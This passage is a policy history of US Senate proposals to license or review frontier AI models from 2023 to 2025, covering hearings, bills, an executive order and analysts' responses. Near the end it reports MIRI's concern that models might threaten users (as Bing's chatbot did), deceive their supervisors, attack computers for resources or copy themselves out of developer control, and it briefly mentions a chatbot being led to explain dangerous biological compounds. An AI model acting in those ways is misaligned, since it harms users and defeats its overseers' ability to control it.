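Earlier in the same exchange, Ossoff had asked whether the law should cover whichever models were the most powerful at a given time or any model above a fixed level of capability. Smith admitted that people in industry, government and universities were still working on this. He said that regulating a model like GPT-4 was relatively easy because it cost so much to build that only a few such models would exist. He thought it would be much harder to regulate a small model, published by an academic, that did only four things well if one of them was helping to create a new virus. A licensing requirement based on size would miss that model, while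 one that covered it might burden thousands of harmless projects.

Dally accepted some licensing, but only for particular uses of AI. He said services in high-risk sectors could face "enhanced licensing and certification requirements when necessary," while less risky ones would need less regulation. A model that chooses a medical procedure can kill a patient, while one that controls a building's temperature can at worst waste power and make people uncomfortable. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction" and trusted people to keep a human between an AI system's output and any serious harm.

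He also doubted that the United States could control who creates models. The parameters of most models, even very large ones, would fit on a large USB drive, and a developer who disliked American rules could train a model elsewhere. No country or company controlled a chokepoint, he said, so customers who could not buy NVIDIA's chips would buy someone else's, and programmers would start writing software for those chips. NVIDIA had an interest in this argument because the framework called for tighter controls on exports of its products. Smith replied that a company should have principles about how people use its technology and that losing business over other people's rights was "the best reason in the world to lose some business."

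Hartzog told the senators that audits, assessments and certifications, the usual methods of regulating AI, were "half measures." He considered them necessary but not sufficient, because companies turn them into box-checking exercises and keep the business model that causes the harm. Three of the framework's four license conditions were internal programs of this kind, and the fourth, testing, could easily become one. Hartzog still praised the senators for combining many tools.

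Hartzog differed most from the senators on facial recognition. They would have licensed its developers, but he wanted to ban biometric surveillance in public places, along with emotion recognition, predictive policing and social scoring. Licensing a product means accepting some version of it, and in his view, lawmakers who begin with guardrails never ask whether a system should exist. He also wanted companies to owe people duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, which the Warren–Graham bill would have imposed and the framework did not include.

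Hirono repeated her doubt from May that one scheme could cover something so widespread, and asked what a "half measure" meant for a technology that people can use in any endeavor. A licensing bill would have needed Republican votes, but Kennedy, a Republican, said the Senate was far from ready to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose." He expected baby steps, such as his bill with Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, to tell consumers when they are dealing with a "robot" and who owns it.

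### What policy analysts made of it

The executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. But in its analysis of the framework, CSET wrote that before the government could license companies, it had to define the safety, responsibility and harm that it wanted them to address. CSET suggested starting with records of past harm, such as those in the AI Incident Database. This would work for harms like wrongful arrests or dangerous medical advice, but would help much less with a catastrophe that has no precedent.

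The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, gave the framework its warmest response. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), published on October 24, urged Congress to turn the framework into law. The group thought runaway AI progress could become catastrophic within three to ten years. It wanted specific criteria for which systems needed a license, and wanted the oversight body to adjust them as algorithms became more efficient. The body would examine a model's safeguards, the company's protection against theft, and the model's dangerous capabilities, such as designing bioweapons, writing malware and copying itself.

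The Center for AI Policy also proposed a fast-track exemption for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those used for self-driving vehicles and fraud detection. The exemption would have helped small firms and limited the agency's workload, but it would also have changed the purpose of the license. Facial recognition, the senators' own example of a high-risk use, might have qualified for the exemption because it can lead to wrongful arrests but not to a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

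The group went further than the senators on lawsuits. It wanted developers of advanced AI to have an explicit duty of care to the public. If a model caused more than $100 million in tangible damage, its developer would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence. The group argued that AI changes too quickly for courts to rely on an accepted standard of careful work. It also wanted victims to be able to collect from the developer when the person who misused a model could not pay.

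Opponents of AI licensing had mostly made their case before the framework appeared, and it gave them few new details to attack. It also did little to answer their objections about small firms, open models or foreign developers. In testimony to a House committee in March 2024, Adam Thierer of R Street defended the opposite approach, in which the United States had let digital technologies be "born free" and dealt with problems later through flexible rules and negotiation among the interested parties (Thierer, 2024). Blumenthal and Hawley thought this approach had produced the harms of social media.

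### A second hearing and no bill

At the September 2023 hearing, Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year, but the year ended without a bill. According to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the subcommittee held its sixth AI hearing of that Congress on September 17, 2024, and Blumenthal was still describing a "draft framework." The copy that AGORA collected the next day had the same text as the original.

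Of the four witnesses, William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, Helen Toner had served on its board until November 2023, Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Meta. Their testimony gave the senators firsthand evidence, missing in 2023, of how well companies' own safety procedures worked (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

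Saunders testified that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said the company repeatedly put speed ahead of rigorous testing. Toner described a board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to approve releases jointly. Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. A year earlier, Smith had asked the same subcommittee for a government license before deployment. The episode was a good argument for one, because it showed that a company under commercial pressure could skip an approval process it had helped create if no outside body enforced it.

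Of the witnesses, only David Harris explicitly argued for licensing. Saunders endorsed the framework's independent oversight organization and transparency rules, along with outside testing before and after release. Toner recommended lighter measures: transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, research on measuring AI, outside audits, whistleblower protections, more technical experts in government, and clearer liability rules. Mitchell mainly wanted federal research funding and required documentation. By then the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had also reached voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Toner and Mitchell welcomed the agreements, though neither had seen the details. The agreements provided some of the testing in the framework without a new law, but the companies could withdraw.

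The framework had not settled what licensing would achieve, and a year later Kennedy asked, "What good is licensing going to do?" David Harris compared AI to law and medicine, in which people need a license to practice and can lose it for violating the profession's code. Kennedy asked what the code for AI would contain. Harris suggested that systems should not harm people, discriminate or give incorrect advice that leads to harm. Kennedy then asked whether the government would need an agency to enforce the code, and Harris mentioned a law professor's proposal for a malpractice regime for AI engineers.

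This was a different license from the one Smith had described. The Federal Aviation Administration examines an airplane design before anyone can buy the airplane, while a medical board mostly disciplines doctors after they do something wrong. The framework was loose enough to allow either approach, which had helped it attract supporters but made it hard to explain to a skeptic. Kennedy then asked why existing liability law was not enough. Toner answered that the law did not clearly divide responsibility among the companies that develop, adapt and sell an AI system.

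David Harris, who had helped write two California bills on election deepfakes, also said he wanted Congress rather than the states to act, because he thought licensing, registration and liability would cost too much for a single state to enforce, especially one with a budget deficit. But Congress was struggling to pass even narrow bills. Klobuchar said that two bills on AI in elections, including the one she had introduced with Hawley a year earlier, had passed the Rules Committee and then stalled because Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, objected.

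Blumenthal remained optimistic that AI rules could win similar support to his Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate had recently approved by 91 votes to 3. He told Durbin that he would not hold him to supporting the bill, because the text was important, and that he hoped the text would be available "very, very shortly." He and Hawley do not appear to have published a full text before the Congress ended in January 2025. Their bill on evaluating the risks of advanced AI followed in September 2025.

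## The Senate leadership's alternative: forums, a roadmap and lighter rules

While Blumenthal and Hawley worked toward a licensing requirement, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, ran a separate effort to write AI law. He announced his plan, the SAFE Innovation Framework, on June 21, 2023, five weeks after Altman testified. He was speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values and fair elections) and explainability (letting users understand why an AI system gave a particular answer).

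In the speech, which appears in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer said that innovation "must be our north star." He wanted guardrails on how companies develop, audit and deploy AI, but he did not mention a license or a new agency. He left open how far the government should intervene and how to balance open and private AI systems.

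Schumer thought AI would change before senators could act if they relied on ordinary hearings, where they take turns asking five minutes of questions. He planned instead to bring experts together in "AI Insight Forums" and do "years of work in a matter of months." Three senators joined him in leading the effort: Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Committees would still write the bills. The four senators could set an agenda, but as a group they could not send a bill to the Senate floor, which Schumer controlled.

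### The Insight Forums

The group held nine forums between September 13 and December 6, 2023, and heard from more than 150 experts. The first drew the most attention. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended, as did the heads of Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM, several union leaders and civil rights advocates. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reported that more than 65 senators came but could not ask questions. Each guest had three minutes to speak, then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion.

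When Schumer asked whether the government had a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand, but they disagreed about licenses. *Top U.S. tech leaders at Senate meeting agree AI regulation is needed* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that Altman wanted a licensing regime, while IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said it would stifle innovation. Some guests wanted a new agency, and others preferred to rely on bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (Roll Call, 2023) quotes Schumer as saying that some people had mentioned licensing and testing but "no consensus emerged yet."

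Schumer left open the possibility of an agency, calling it "one of the biggest questions we have to answer," as Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, and Musk thought Congress would probably create one. Bennet, whose platform commission bill was then four months old, posted that the day had made clear the need for a new independent agency. In the House, Speaker Kevin McCarthy opposed one, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2023).

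The guests came closer to agreement on testing. An attendee told the Associated Press that there seemed to be broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems, which Congress could require without creating a licensing system. The guests disagreed about what such tests would show. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology reportedly said that his group had gotten Meta's Llama 2 model to explain how to make dangerous biological compounds. Zuckerberg replied that similar instructions were already available online, according to Search Engine Journal. Critics of licensing had made the same point that summer about the chatbots in the MIT exercise.

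Two sponsors of licensing proposals were among the strongest critics of the format. Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech." Warren went, but called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent." Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute estimated the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public. The later forums were more balanced. By Miller's count, 44 of the first 108 participants came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The forums remained closed to the press, so the public had to rely on written statements and what participants chose to repeat.

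Licensing came up again at the second forum, on October 24. In VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging*, Evan Smith, who runs the supply-chain software company Altana, said the most extreme proposals included a federal agency to "regulate and license all things AI." He was glad that others had objected firmly, because he did not want five or six companies to control the technology. Few people had proposed licensing all AI, but a license limited to frontier models would have left him with the same worry. On November 8, Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge argued for an expert regulator of digital platforms that could keep up with innovation.

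The eighth forum, on December 6, dealt with catastrophic risks, Altman's main reason for wanting a license. Schumer began by giving each of the 17 participants 30 seconds to state the probability that AI would end in disaster. Stuart Russell, who had testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July, rejected the question, saying that disaster depended on what people decided and that a forecast made it sound like the weather. He also noticed that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. The participants discussed regulatory bodies and risk thresholds, but Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla were the only senators besides the hosts to attend any part of the session. After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in.

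### The roadmap of May 2024

On May 15, 2024, the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap for the committees. Their most specific recommendation was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense, as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier advisory body. Its chairman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had suggested the same amount at the first forum, according to a participant quoted by Roll Call.

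The senators wanted existing laws to apply consistently to AI and asked each committee to look for gaps in its own field. They did not recommend a license or a new regulator. Where necessary, Congress could add "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses," which was close to what IBM had asked for a year earlier.

The senators encouraged companies to test general-purpose models thoroughly and not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards. Compliance would have been voluntary, and industry would have had a large say in the standards. The senators also asked the committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation." Kennedy had asked Altman for a list of tests in May 2023, but a year later the Senate's leaders had not decided when testing should be compulsory or what should happen to a model that failed.

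They did favor rules based on a model's capabilities, with substitute measures where tests were not good enough. Microsoft had recommended much the same in 2023, as had Anderljung and colleagues, with compute as the substitute.

The senators considered stronger controls for national security. Here, too, they asked the committees only for a method of deciding, in this case when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Energy Department does with information about nuclear weapons. Classification could keep a model off the market even more completely than refusing it a license.

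Frazier (2024) noted in *The Road to Regulating AI* that the roadmap drew criticism for its focus on innovation and its lack of detail. A stronger document would have been hard for all four senators to sign. Young had said in September that he took part to make sure Congress acted, but not "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require." Schumer had also lowered his aims. In June 2023 he promised to work hard on comprehensive legislation, but in May 2024 he said the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan," according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). Committees would turn parts of the roadmap into separate bills, and he said Klobuchar's election rules were almost ready.

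### Self-certification in the Thune–Klobuchar bill

Senators who wanted lighter rules than licensing had already produced a full bill. On November 15, 2023, Klobuchar and John Thune of South Dakota, the second-ranking Senate Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312. Four other members of the Commerce Committee, two from each party, joined them. Inside Global Tech's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Introduce New AI Transparency Legislation* (2023) described the bill as one of the first with specific text for regulating AI testing across industries.

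Thune presented his AI certification bill as an alternative to the "more heavy-handed regulatory approaches" he expected from Schumer and others, according to a September 2023 note by Akin Gump. His office told Axios that self-certification, in which a company itself declares that its product meets the government's standards, was better than licensing because it would create fewer bottlenecks with the government and allow more innovation (*Thune readies AI certification bill*, 2023).

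American carmakers already work this way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards, the manufacturer certifies that each car meets them, and the agency later tests some cars and can order recalls. Several clauses in S. 3312 closely follow the car safety law. For example, a company could not certify a system if it would have known, using reasonable care, that the certificate was false. Brad Smith of Microsoft had instead compared AI to airplanes, which need approval before sale.

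The bill's text, in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023), set different duties for three kinds of AI:

- Critical-impact systems helped to make important decisions about collecting people's biometric data without their consent, running critical infrastructure, or criminal justice. The organization operating the system had to assess its risks and certify that it met federal standards.
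- High-impact systems were specifically designed for decisions about a person's access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance. The operator had to send the Commerce Department a report before using the system and every year afterward.
- Generative AI on public websites and apps required only a notice to users, and small platforms were exempt.

A system counted as critical-impact or high-impact only if it also posed a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. Military and intelligence systems were exempt.

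Frontier developers would have had few duties under these rules. GPT-4 would not have counted as high-impact, because OpenAI had not designed it specifically to choose tenants or approve loans. If an electric utility had used the model to run part of the grid, the utility would most likely have had to assess the risks and certify the system. OpenAI would have had to give the utility information about the model's training data, known limitations and risks, and tell ChatGPT's users that they were reading AI-generated content.

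The bill mostly covered the same harms as IBM's "precision regulation," such as unfair loan decisions and unsafe control of infrastructure. Its definition of "significant risk" made catastrophes harder to include because it required a combination of "severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration" harm. Read literally, the definition would exclude a model that gave a terrorist a small chance of starting a pandemic, because the risk would be severe but not highly probable.

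The bill would have given the Commerce Department some power over covered systems, but not the power to approve them. An organization would have had to finish its risk assessment at least 30 days before releasing a critical-impact system to the public. It would then have had 90 days to report the assessment to the department, so it could have sent the report up to 60 days after the release. The bill expressly barred the Secretary of Commerce from prohibiting a release based on that report. Organizations would not have had to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information, and a company might have put its most worrying test results in that category.

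The bill capped fines for most violations at the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved, while the Bennet–Welch commission could have fined a platform up to 15 percent of its worldwide revenue. For intentional violations, the department could impose a much stronger penalty by banning the organization from deploying a critical-impact system. This resembled revoking a license, except that officials would have had to find a deliberate violation first. Unlike the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, the bill did not let injured people sue.

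S. 3312 would not have created a new regulator. The Commerce Department would write the testing standards with the help of an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities and consumer groups. NIST would recommend rules on high-impact AI to other federal agencies, which would have 90 days to accept them or explain why not. This approach was close to Montgomery's idea of making every agency an AI agency, and IBM endorsed the bill.

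Car companies can certify their own products because the government has written precise standards for things such as brakes and seat belts. The Commerce Department had nothing comparable for AI in 2023. The bill gave it a year to write a plan, and it could not issue standards until the plan was finished. Each standard would normally take effect at least 180 days after the department issued it, so if officials used the full year, companies would have had no standards to certify against for at least 18 months.

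Altman's license had the same gap, but a licensing agency could have held a model back until the standards were ready, while S. 3312 would have let companies keep releasing systems in the meantime. The sponsors accepted this delay deliberately. Thune told the Senate that the bill did not "rush us into regulations" before lawmakers knew what needed regulating (Senator Thune's office, 2023). That argument was reasonable for hiring software, whose errors officials can find and correct, but much weaker for the dangers that had led Altman to ask for a license.

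The Commerce Committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, taking it further than any of the licensing plans got. The committee formally reported it, with an amendment, on December 18, about two weeks before the Congress ended. It went onto the Senate calendar as number 723 but never received a floor vote.

### Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute

Meanwhile, President Biden acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, two days before the third and fourth Insight Forums. Thune complained that the order assumed AI was bad and needed "heavy-handed government intervention," but its main requirement for private developers was to report information.

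Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defense and demand information from companies. It applied to "dual-use foundation models," general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious danger to security or public health. The order's examples were helping people without expertise make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. These dangers were much closer to Altman's concerns than the harms in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework or S. 3312.

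A company developing such a model, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The department was to define which models were covered. Until then, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23. The biological threshold was lower because a much smaller model might be dangerous if it specialized in biology.

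Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and capacity. The order covered clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second and had sufficiently fast connections between their machines. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Officials would therefore have known where companies could train a covered model even if nobody had announced one. In May, Microsoft had proposed requiring a license for such data centers, but the order required only reporting.

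The department could revise the thresholds without a new act of Congress. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it.

A president can direct agencies to use only the powers Congress has given them, and no law let an agency block the release of an AI model. A company could have reported that its model helped amateurs make a pathogen and then legally released the model the next day. Willfully refusing to report carried a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Biden also could not create a licensing commission, give people a new right to sue or spend money that Congress had not appropriated.

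The order directed NIST to develop guidelines for testing AI, and in November 2023 the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute there to do much of this work. The institute could examine a model only with the developer's cooperation. Under its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, it could review their models before release and recommend changes, but it could not require those changes, and the companies did not need a license to release the models.

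Congress had not created the institute, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress. The Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178, would have established it in law. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the bill in April 2024 with Young, Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn. Under the bill, the institute would have developed research, standards and partnerships with industry, but it would have had no authority to approve models. The committee passed the bill on the same day as S. 3312, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. The House Science Committee approved a similar bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, that September. Neither bill reached a vote in its full chamber.

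The institute continued after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

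## The Romney group's plan for extreme risks, April to December 2024

On April 16, 2024, a month before Schumer's working group published its roadmap, four senators sent it a letter and a two-page framework asking it to consider licensing frontier AI. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sat with the Democrats. The framework addressed only the danger that advanced AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Romney had told a Senate hearing the previous September that he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful, according to KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*.

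In the letter, included in Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), the senators mentioned disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs. They wrote that their plan would add to proposals on those subjects, not replace them. Blumenthal and Hawley, by contrast, had listed most of those harms but left out biological weapons.

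The senators cited warnings from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department. They also cited work by the RAND Corporation, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and others, which suggested that some AI models could help people make or use biological weapons. They conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of this information online, especially with training in the field, but they worried about a single tool that gathered it for people without expertise. That is a reasonable answer to critics who had found the chatbots' advice on Wikipedia, but it assumes that would-be attackers mostly lack knowledge, when they may also lack laboratory skill or materials.

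### A license for four risks

The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. A model also had to be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators said the framework would cover only models that nobody had developed yet.

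The clause on specialized models would have had little effect, because the senators did not adopt Biden's much lower threshold for biological models. The plan would not have covered a virus-design model trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the plan's 10^26 threshold.

The government would have checked frontier AI at three points:

- **Hardware.** Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report big purchases or heavy use. They would also vet their customers, especially foreign ones.
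- **Development.** A developer would notify the overseer before starting to train a frontier model. It would build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards, so that nobody could steal or leak the model.
- **Deployment.** Before release, the model would undergo an evaluation and the developer would need a license.

The hardware reports could have alerted officials to an undeclared training run. The cybersecurity rules dealt with theft before release, a gap in the license that Brad Smith had described to Ossoff in September 2023. But the senators did not propose letting the overseer stop a training run, and a company only had to give notice before starting one.

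The evaluation would have considered only whether a model had enough safeguards against the four risks, so officials could not have refused a license because a chatbot gave biased answers about job applicants or false information about where to vote. The proposed license was therefore much narrower than the one Blumenthal and Hawley wanted, with clearer grounds for refusal.

The license would also have come in tiers. A developer could have published a low-risk model for anyone to download, while a riskier one might have been available only to vetted customers or for limited public use. For example, the overseer could have let vaccine laboratories use a model that was unusually good at designing viruses without letting the developer put it on the open internet.

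The senators offered four options for the overseer. The first was an interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. The second was the Commerce Department, which already contained the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The third was the Energy Department, which had supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets. The fourth was a new agency, and its rationale was that frontier models did not fit neatly into any existing agency's field. Under any option, the staff would combine AI scientists with weapons and security specialists, some of them on loan from other agencies.

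CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier* pointed out in 2025 that the framework included no penalties. CSET also warned that a licensing system would have to protect national security without making licenses too hard for newer firms to get. The senators had said in their letter that new requirements should not keep out new companies, but the framework offered them no exemption or help beyond the high threshold.

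The senators invited comments until May 17, according to Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Schumer's group published its roadmap two days before the deadline.

### The bill of December 19, 2024

Seven months later the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, S. 5616. They kept most of the April plan's scope, chose one of its four options for the overseer, and changed the overseer's powers.

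| | April framework | December bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who was covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that were general-purpose or built for the risky fields; large sellers and renters of computing hardware | Developers of similar models, if people in the United States could use them; chip sellers, cloud providers and owners of the largest data centers |
| Which harms counted | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |
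| What the government could do | Grant or refuse a license, or limit who could use the model | Review a model and block its release |
| Where the body would sit | Interagency body, Commerce, Energy or a new agency | A new office in Commerce |

Adding radiological risks filled a gap. The senators' original list included nuclear weapons but not radiological ones, even though one of the studies in the April letter was about instructions for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material.

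The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. A new under secretary with national security experience, confirmed by the Senate, would have led it. The office would have had to coordinate with eight other agencies, including the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and each would have had to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill combined the Commerce option with the interagency one.

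The bill also addressed hiring, which had worried Blumenthal and others in 2023. The under secretary could have appointed up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and set their pay, which would have helped the office compete with AI companies for staff. The bill would have authorized $50 million in total, while the Bennet–Welch commission's budget would have reached $500 million a year. The office's job was much smaller, but it would have had to monitor chip sellers, cloud companies and data centers as well as a few laboratories.

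### Models, chips and data centers

The plan covered foreign developers if people in the United States could use their models. A Chinese model that Americans could download would count if it was large enough, although the government could do little to punish a developer with no American staff or assets. The condition was also awkwardly drafted, because developers were supposed to test a model before release, when no outside user could access it. Officials would presumably have read the clause to include models that developers intended to offer to Americans.

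The bill counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further for a particular purpose) as a developer. This would have included customers who made a model more dangerous after its release, but also a start-up that downloaded a large model and adapted it to answer customers' questions. The start-up would have had to follow the same testing and security standards as the model's maker.

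The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had asked for a threshold that officials could change quickly. MIRI (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halved about every eight months. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could only recommend changes to Congress, at least once every two years. At MIRI's rate, the compute needed to match a model at the threshold would fall eightfold in two years, to about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and Congress would still have to pass a new law to change the threshold.

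The April plan would have required hardware sellers to report any large purchase. The December bill would have required sellers of advanced chips and providers of cloud computing to follow "know-your-customer" standards, but only when dealing with foreign persons. They would have had to record the customer's name, the place of use and the real owners, and report transactions that might threaten national security. Because the bill set no minimum purchase, a cloud company might have had to collect these details from a foreign student renting a small server.

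The bill treated any company organized under American law as a US person, so a foreign buyer could have avoided the standards' checks by setting up an American subsidiary.

Owners of data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second, the same figure as in Biden's order, would have reported only their names and locations. Developers would no longer have had to give notice before training. Instead, they would have reported on how they followed two sets of required standards, one for protecting model weights from theft and the other for red teaming and similar techniques during development. The red-teaming standards could have addressed only the five listed risks.

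### How the review would work

The office had to design an evaluation and a standard rubric for judging the results. The sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test" in Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, because the developer would run it. The review would then proceed as follows:

1. The developer sent the results to the office with a written notice that it wanted to release the model.
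2. The under secretary could open a review, and had 90 days from accepting the notice to complete it. The office could demand further materials from the developer.
3. The under secretary could prohibit the release after finding that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The office had to notify the developer within five days of finishing the review.
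4. The office had to explain a prohibition. The developer could then ask for a second review, which could take another 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who also had 90 days.

This was much closer than any earlier proposal to the list of tests Kennedy had requested from Altman. The office would compare a model with a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without a covered frontier model. The test in effect incorporated the Wikipedia objection, since a model would not have increased the risk if someone could already get the same help from a textbook or a search engine.

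The baseline excluded only covered frontier models, so it presumably included help from smaller ones. As small models improved, a person without a frontier model could do more harm, and the office would have to judge each new frontier model against that higher baseline. The sponsors left open whether the "person" in the comparison was a beginner or a trained biologist, which could decide the result for many models.

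The office would also have had only a year from the bill's enactment to finish its evaluation, rubric, customer standards, red-teaming standards and regulations. If Commerce took the full 180 days to set up the office, about six months would have remained. A developer whose model failed its first review could lose more than six months to the prohibition, a successful second review and the notices, during which a competitor might release a better model.

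Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. A company that broke any other part of the law, or a regulation under it, could be fined up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The largest companies could afford those fines, so the threat of prison for their executives would probably have deterred them more.

### From permission to prohibition

The December bill does not contain the word "license," and it dropped the April framework's requirement that a company get the overseer's approval before releasing a frontier model. Under the bill, a company could release the model unless the under secretary prohibited it.

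The two systems would have differed most when officials did nothing. If a licensing office lacked staff or could not agree on a test, companies would have had to wait, but if the December office had the same problem, the 90 days would have run out and the model could have gone on sale. The under secretary did not have to open a review, so an administration that disliked the law could have made it almost meaningless by opening none. Under the framework, it would have had to keep issuing licenses.

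Hassan's announcement promised "a presumption of approval to prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment," and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* repeated the phrase. The bill contained no such presumption. It required officials to act if they wanted to stop a release, which would have had a similar effect, but it did not tell them how to decide doubtful cases.

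In December, the sponsors also likened the review itself to the work of CFIUS, which the group had used in April as an example of how to organize the overseer. CFIUS normally has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, and the bill allowed the same total of 90 days.

A second, more serious drafting gap was that the bill required developers to send notice before release but did not say how long before. It prohibited the release of a model only if the under secretary had already blocked it. Read literally, the bill would have let a company send its results on Monday and publish the model's weights on Tuesday, and a later prohibition could not have recalled the copies. The bill would have allowed the Commerce Department to close the gap with a regulation on timing.

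The bill also dropped the tiers. It let the under secretary prohibit a model's release but did not mention approving it for only some customers. Officials might therefore have had to either let everyone use the virus-designing model or keep it even from vaccine laboratories. It was unclear whether they could withdraw a model found to be dangerous after the review period, a power that Altman and Graham had both wanted in 2023.

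The senators' December proposal called for review of models before deployment, with a power to block their release. It was weaker in some respects than the license proposed in April, but it was legislation Congress could have passed, and it included penalties, deadlines and a right of appeal that the two-page framework had lacked. It was the only Senate plan for frontier models in 2023 and 2024 written as formal legal text with a power to stop a release on safety grounds.

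### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

In April the senators said the evaluation would consider only four risks, and in December they wrote that the office "may not require" companies to use its evaluation to test for any others. MIRI's main criticism, sent to Romney's office on the last day for comments, was that the four risks left out the AI system itself as a source of danger.

All the risks in the plan involve a person who misuses a model. MIRI was also concerned about what it called model autonomy, in which a system causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. Its example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users in 2023. The harm was minor, but Microsoft had not intended or predicted it. MIRI argued that developers understood little about how their models worked internally and so could not reliably predict what the models would do in new situations.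 As models became more capable and acted more independently, similar failures could do much more harm. A model might attack other computers to obtain resources, deceive the people supervising it, or copy itself out of the developer's control.

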